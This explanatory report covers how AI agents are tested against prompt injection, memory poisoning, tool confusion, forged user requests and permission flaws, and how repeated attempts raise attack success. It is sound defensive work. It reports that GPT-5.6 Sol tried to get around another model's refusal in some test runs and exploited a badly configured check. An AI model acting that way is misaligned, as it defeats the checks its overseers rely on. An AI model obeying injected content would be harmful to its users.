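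The coding results also depend on a second model. When a safety classifier flags a request that may involve hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. Every successful attack in both coding tests came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the roughly 3,200 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Testing Fable 5.1 alone would have made the product look much safer than it was.

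OpenAI runs a similar test with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages are success rates in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

### What a 1% success rate means

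An attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt on an agent independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). At a success rate of 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 1,000 attempts, which is still easy for someone who sends email in bulk.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Two agents can each fail 1% of tests in different ways. The first has a 1% chance of failing at any task, while the second always fails at one task in a hundred and never at the rest. If an attacker picks a task at random and makes 100 attempts on it, the chance of success is 63% against the first agent and only 1% against the second. Differences in failure rate between tasks always make the true chance of success lower than the figure calculated by assuming independent attempts.

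Published results fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would rise to 38% for ten and 99% for 100. In Anthropic's test with the older coding attacker, attempts succeeded 9.26% of the time on average. At that rate, at least one success in 200 attempts would be almost certain, yet all 200 attempts failed in nine of the 40 scenarios.

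The figure can also rise if the attacker learns from each failure, or fall if the vendor notices early attempts and blocks later ones. Attempts on different people can succeed or fail together, because an email that defeats an assistant for one user will probably work on many of that assistant's other users.

Developers should measure repeated attempts directly and report how many scenarios failed at least once. Anthropic's safeguards cut the stronger coding attacker's share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Results also depend on the surface. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that an attacker who made 200 attempts in a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards.

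### Requests that look like the user's own

An injection test measures how a model treats hostile content, so it cannot detect a caller identity flaw, in which the attacker's request reaches the model as if the user had sent it.

The model could still refuse a request because it is harmful, but that is a separate ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but in tests of coding and computer use it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Better refusals would not solve the problem, because a forged request to read the user's mail looks like a normal one.

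### Which test suits which family

Three kinds of test are relevant. In a model test, testers give the agent hostile content and count how often it complies. In a software test, they check the surrounding code, ideally with the model replaced by a simple program that requests forbidden actions. That program's requests don't depend on how persuasive an attack is, so the test also covers the case where an attacker has completely misled the model. In a design review, people trace who or what can influence each decision the product makes.

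| Family | What would reveal it | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Caller identity assumed from origin, location or name | Design review to list the routes, then software tests | A task starts only when the product has evidence that the owner asked for it |
| Untrusted content read with a way out for data | Model test for how often the agent complies, software test for the way out | Whatever the model writes, data goes only to destinations the owner has approved |
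| Tool confusion | Model test with several tools connected, software test for changed descriptions | One supplier's text cannot redirect another supplier's tool, and a changed description needs new approval |
| Memory poisoning | Model test over several sessions, software test of how entries are stored | Every entry keeps its source, and outside text cannot authorise a later action |
| Limits the agent can influence | Design review, then software tests | The agent cannot change any value that its limits depend on |
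| Oversized or shared agent identity | Software test of permissions, design review of what the agent needs | One agent's credentials do not give access to another agent's data or tools unless the owner has allowed it |

Model tests help with three of the six families, and each of those three also needs a software test. For the caller identity family, the design review comes first, to list every route by which the agent accepts tasks, because the team can't test a route it has forgotten. An assistant might accept tasks from its own window, the vendor's website, a link, a phone app and a schedule. An ordinary automated test can then check each route.

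Tool confusion and memory poisoning need longer model tests than most benchmarks provide. Testing one tool at a time would miss a tool description that affects a different tool. A memory test needs at least two sessions, preferably with harmless ones in between. It should record separately, as MPBench does, whether the agent stored the false entry and whether it later acted on it.

It is easy to confuse whether an agent respects a limit with whether it can influence that limit. OpenAI tested whether agents respect limits in a simulated workplace where a second model had just refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by asking for much the same thing again, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured check. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the refusal. That is an improvement in the model, but the gaps would have been there for any model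 that an attacker had misled. To find such gaps, a tester has to work out what the check depends on and whether the agent can change it.

A tester can check for oversized permissions without staging an attack, for example by creating two agents with the default settings and seeing whether one can read the other's memory. Unlike an injection test, this check gives a yes or no answer that does not change when the vendor switches to a new model.

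### Testing the family after a patch

When a vendor fixes a reported flaw, it usually adds a test to catch that flaw if it returns. That test can pass while other flaws in the same family remain. After Anthropic's January repair to Claude for Chrome, a test that sent a prompt from the wrong subdomain would have passed, but a test of the broader property that only the user can start a task would have failed, and kept failing through the later patches.

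Testing for a family means checking the same property everywhere it should hold. When OpenClaw's maintainers found that one chat adapter accepted a changeable name, they had reason to check the other 14. OpenAI could have run its test of image addresses on every ChatGPT app, not just the website. The extra tests often take little work because the hard part is stating the property correctly. OpenClaw's automated test for Telegram usernames, for example, counted the unsafe result as a pass.

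These tests should cover the whole product, including parts from other companies. A test of Anthropic's own code would have missed the outdated CAPTCHA where the ShadowPrompt attack began, and ForcedLeak similarly relied on an expired domain. Anthropic lists embedded documents, advertisements and scripts loaded by a page among the places where a browser agent may encounter hostile instructions. A vendor cannot audit every advertisement, but it can list the outside components and addresses that its product trusts and remove those it no longer uses.

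Testers should also use the settings that customers will have. AgentCore's default role was dangerous even though customers could write a narrower one. Testers should report results separately for any mode that skips approvals, because an average over all modes would hide the risk to people who choose it.

Default settings can mislead testers too. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier system cards had used extended reasoning, because Anthropic had changed the default for its newer models and the test software had not set the option explicitly. The September card corrects the error.

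### Attempts to assess whole products

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) review for the second quarter of 2026 tried to compare 100 agents as products, scoring each on how many ways an attacker could reach it, how much damage it could do and what defences it had. It rated coding agents and agents that operate a computer as the riskiest. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) calls the review independent but does not identify who carried it out or explain whether the reviewers attacked the agents or scored them from their documentation.

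The review placed 11% of the agents in a group that combines many routes of attack with strong defences. The article's headline wrongly presents this figure as the share that "survive a single hostile document". The figure does not measure how many attacks succeeded, and an agent with few routes of attack would fall outside the group however safe it was. The three dimensions are still a sensible way to compare products.

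Tech Times also describes BeSafe-Bench, which tested whether 13 agents could finish tasks while obeying every safety constraint. None did so on even 40% of the tasks. Scoring task completion and safety together is a good idea, because an agent could get a perfect score on an injection test by refusing to read anything.

It is hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software in a ranking of finished products. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, based on a study of 14 models, that uses adaptive attacks and isolates individual variables. Isolating variables helps a developer find what caused a change in the results, and it complements product tests, which show how the parts work together.

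Official guidance supports both approaches. In January 2025, the NIST institute that later became CAISI published an experiment that tested hijacking attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks written for the experiment raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Repeating attacks up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The institute advised evaluators to keep updating their attacks and to allow for repeated attempts. It also advised them to report results for each harmful task separately, because sending a harmless email and running malicious code should not count equally.

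A developer could also plan tests from the list of agent components in the joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies. An injection benchmark with no memory and only one set of tools would leave much of that list untested.

### Cost, daily releases and tests that become targets

Thorough model tests are expensive. Running 40 scenarios 200 times each takes 8,000 runs, and testing with and without safeguards doubles that. A small company may not be able to afford this for every release. Software tests that replace the model with a simple program are probably a better place for it to start, because they cost far less and cover the families that injection benchmarks miss.

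Daily releases make a full review of each version impractical, but most releases don't change what the product trusts. A team can run its software tests on every version and save the design review for changes that add a tool, a permission or a new way to start a task. Model tests need a different schedule, because a hosted model can change even when the product's code doesn't. The team should also run them after adding a fallback model or rewording a tool description.

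A harder problem is that developers may train models to do well on the tests. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its production models and to evaluate them. The training makes the models stronger, but a good score against GPT-Red may be weaker evidence of how they would handle an attacker who works differently. OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. The same precaution would make its injection figures more convincing. The improvement from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark is useful outside evidence that the models also improved against attacks other than GPT-Red's.

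Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models did so well on them that the results no longer distinguished between models. Developers have to keep adding new attacks for the results to remain informative.

Engineers can also fit software to a test by blocking only the exact request it makes. Testers can prevent this more easily, by varying the request and the route while checking the same security property. A rule that blocks every unapproved address should work against different attackers, whereas a model that has learned to resist one attacker's style may fail against another's.

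### Restricting the design

Some security researchers would put most of the effort into limiting what agents can do. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a simple version of this idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

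An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. A person should approve its actions, or the product should have another reliable way to check them. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns stolen data, but the rule's third property is broader and also covers an agent that deletes files or makes a payment.

The inbox assistant has all three properties if it reads strangers' mail, can search the user's archive and can send replies. Under the rule, it could summarise messages by itself but would have to ask before sending anything. It could also send replies without asking in a session where it read only messages from trusted colleagues, if it could reliably identify those colleagues.

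The case for putting design first is strong. If an agent has no way to send data out, a hostile email cannot make it leak any, and nobody has to estimate how often the model would comply. The limit also holds against new attacks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so a design that depends on the model resisting every attack is a poor way to protect anything valuable.

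However, the rule works only if the developer correctly identifies which properties the agent has. Anthropic's extension treated a forged request as the user's, so a developer applying the rule might have concluded that the session contained no untrustworthy input. Memory can cause a similar mistake, because a session with no new outside content may still load a note the agent took from a hostile web page weeks earlier. Even then, two properties can be enough for harm, since an agent with no private data can still follow a stranger's instruction to delete a public file.

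Restrictions therefore need testing as much as models do. One of the ReLeak attacks relied on a failed block on traffic from Copilot's code sandbox. A software test that tried to make a connection from inside the sandbox could have caught this failure before release, without any hostile email or any measurement of the model.
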